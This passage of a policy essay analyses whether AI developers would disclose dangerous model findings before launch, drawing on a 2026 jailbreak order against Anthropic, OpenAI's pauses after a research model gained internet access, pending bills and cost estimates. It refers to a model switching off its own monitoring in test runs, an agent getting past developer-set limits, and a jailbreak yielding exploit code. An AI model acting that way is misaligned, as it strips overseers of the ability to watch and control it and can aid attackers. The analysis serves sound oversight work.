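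If the officials are right, Anthropic could have kept control of its product by pausing voluntarily, an arrangement close to an informal disclosure bargain. But nobody had set out those terms beforehand, so a developer couldn't have planned around them.

The jailbreak also looks minor in hindsight. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested on the same problem could write that code, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique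 in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

Other developers could reasonably conclude that they can lose a launch over even a small flaw. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that the harm to the company's reputation could be significant whatever the outcome.

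Yet Anthropic responded by offering the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) interpreted this as an effort to avoid more delays. That motive makes sense for a flaw that outsiders can find, because hiding it no longer secures the launch if the government can reverse the launch a few days later. The same motive gives a developer much less reason to report a flaw that appears only in its internal tests.

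### When developers held back by themselves

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, because it could find unknown security flaws and combine them into working attacks. Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic coordinated with US national security agencies and gave the model to 12 launch partners so they could repair their own software before attackers exploited it. Anthropic later gave access to about 40 more US companies. Although the model was finished, Anthropic gave up general sales of any model in its class for about two months, until Fable 5 was ready.

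This is the best evidence so far that a developer will disclose a danger that limits its own launch. But Anthropic chose the terms and kept some sales. It also gained publicity, because a model that can outdo human hackers is impressive as well as dangerous. A developer would not get that kind of publicity from disclosing that its model switches off its own monitoring.

OpenAI has paused work twice. On 18 August, four weeks after naming its models as the source of the Hugging Face breach, it announced that it was stopping some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the second pause and the controls that followed, including a review before any model moves from research to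 staff use or from staff use to release.

| Case in 2026 | Was a finished product at stake? | Who decided | When the public heard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April | Yes, before general release | Anthropic | When Anthropic announced the limits |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Yes, already in use | Commerce Department | Within hours of the order |
| OpenAI's August pause | No, as far as is known | OpenAI | When OpenAI announced it |
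| OpenAI's September pause | No, as far as is known | OpenAI | OpenAI's November account came after work had resumed |

OpenAI's pauses show that a developer will delay its research by a week or two. Pausing research is easier than cancelling a launch, because customers aren't waiting for a model that has no release date. No developer in the four cases is known to have taken a damaging, hidden finding to an authority and let the authority decide about the launch.

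### Why legal protection leaves the launch exposed

A promise not to sue or fine a developer doesn't oblige anyone to let it release the model. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, shows the difficulty. It would bar governments from using reports to regulate a developer, which might seem to stop them from ordering the developer to hold back a model.

But under the next clause, nothing in these restrictions may limit a federal agency's use of a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. An agency that held back a model because of the six test runs would argue that it was preventing such a risk, and it would probably win. The clause doesn't require the risk to be imminent or even serious. The bill's definition of an agency covers only federal bodies, so a state could not rely on the clause and would need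 its own evidence to stop the launch.

The bill gives the Commerce Secretary no new power to stop a launch. Commerce could use the facts in the report, but it would have to act under another law, such as the export controls it used in June. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was on "very shaky legal ground", so a developer might defeat a similar order in court, though it would probably lose weeks of sales first.

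Congress could narrow the exception to serious risks but could hardly remove it. If officials read that a model was likely to help attackers shut down a power grid, the public would expect them to act, whatever they had promised the developer. A developer would know this and would not believe the promise. Companies would also have an incentive to abuse the promise. A company that expected an evaluator to expose a dangerous model could report it first and then argue that the government was no longer allowed to use the information.

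The two clauses are consistent if the bar on regulation stops officials from punishing a developer or imposing unrelated rules because of what it reported, while the exception lets them contain the particular danger. The bill would be clearer if Congress wrote this into it, but the developer would still face a delayed launch.

### Could a different design lower the cost?

Periodic reports would separate some disclosures from launches. Arnold and Llerena explain that evaluators at METR argue regular reporting removes the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. A quarterly report would also attract less attention, because its arrival doesn't signal that something is wrong. But if a developer finds a problem 20 days before a launch, and its next quarterly report is equally likely to fall on any day of the quarter, the report has only a 22% chance of coming before the launch. Periodic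 reports suit minor findings and internal models, but lawmakers would still need to set a short deadline for disclosing a serious finding made shortly before a launch.

Confidential review before launch could spare a developer the reaction of customers and investors while officials examine the problem. Anthropic has already offered early access, and it is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a way to score jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A common score would help a developer predict whether a finding would stop its launch. No comparable score exists for behaviour such as a model switching off a recorder.

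The June case shows that developers also need to get something in return from review. Officials could promise to answer within 14 days. They could also promise not to order a withdrawal later because of facts the developer had already given them, unless new evidence made those facts look worse. They could still act on anything they hadn't been told. This is probably the most useful promise an authority could make about a launch, because it rewards disclosure without making officials ignore a danger.

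Duties that bind all developers would reduce the fear of falling behind competitors. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has said the company couldn't keep commitments by itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". But even with equal duties, only the developer that found a problem would have to delay its launch. The duties would work better if a finding in one model led officials to run the same test on rival models. In June, Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, yet only Anthropic's models left the market. Some of the fear would remain because foreign developers would be outside the system.

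A limit on how long officials can hold a model would make the loss easier to estimate. The Commerce Secretary's emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would follow these rules:

- A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
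- A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but must make a new finding each time.
- Each order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would be enough.

The developer would lose about $9 million in profit a day, or about $410 million over the first 45 days. If a final order followed immediately, the total would reach about $1.2 billion. These limits would do little to reassure a developer that feared the worst case, but the chance to fix the problem and the stated conditions for release would help a developer whose model could be repaired. They would also have been an improvement on what happened in June, when Anthropic received a letter that gave no specific reasons.

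The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who cited a lesser threat to national security could argue that the procedure didn't apply, and use export controls as before.

Heavier penalties for concealment would encourage disclosure by making silence more expensive. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of sales. A maximum of 3% of annual turnover, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would be about $2 billion at that rate. If a developer expected to pay the full $2 billion when caught, reporting at a cost of $275 million would be cheaper than silence once the chance of detection passed about 14%. An embedded evaluator could plausibly raise the chance of detection to that level.

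### Would the developer speak up anyway?

Developers have reasons to disclose that don't depend on any law. One is that their staff know about the behaviour, and a chief executive who thinks one of them will report it may prefer to report it first. If each of the 20 people in the invented case had a 1% chance of telling an authority, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 18%. At 3% each, it would be about 46%, just above the 43% needed to make reporting worthwhile in the 30-day example.

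Executives may also fear a later disaster. If the fault had a 3% chance of causing $10 billion in losses after release, the expected loss would be $300 million, more than the cost of the delay. However, this is a reason to postpone the launch, and a developer can do that and fix the model without disclosing the fault.

Stated commitments are another reason a developer might disclose, though recent experience makes them look weak. Anthropic said during the June dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. But in February it had dropped its own promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made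 unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does.

Karnofsky's remark points to the most likely way for disclosure to fail, which doesn't require anyone to lie. A tired team that saw the behaviour in six of 400 runs (1.5%) could decide that the model had misunderstood an instruction, move the recording software, repeat the test and find nothing. The lawyers could then conclude that the developer had no reasonable belief that anything reportable had happened, and the system card might mention the episode in a sentence. If the developer could fix the problem, the public would probably learn something about it, after the fix and in the developer's words.

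A developer that couldn't repair the model would have a stronger motive to doubt its own result, and it would probably not take that result to an authority before launch unless an evaluator or a worried employee already had it. The reporting rule suggested earlier, which covers any agent that gets past a limit its developer set, would require the developer to report the six runs before arguing about what they meant.
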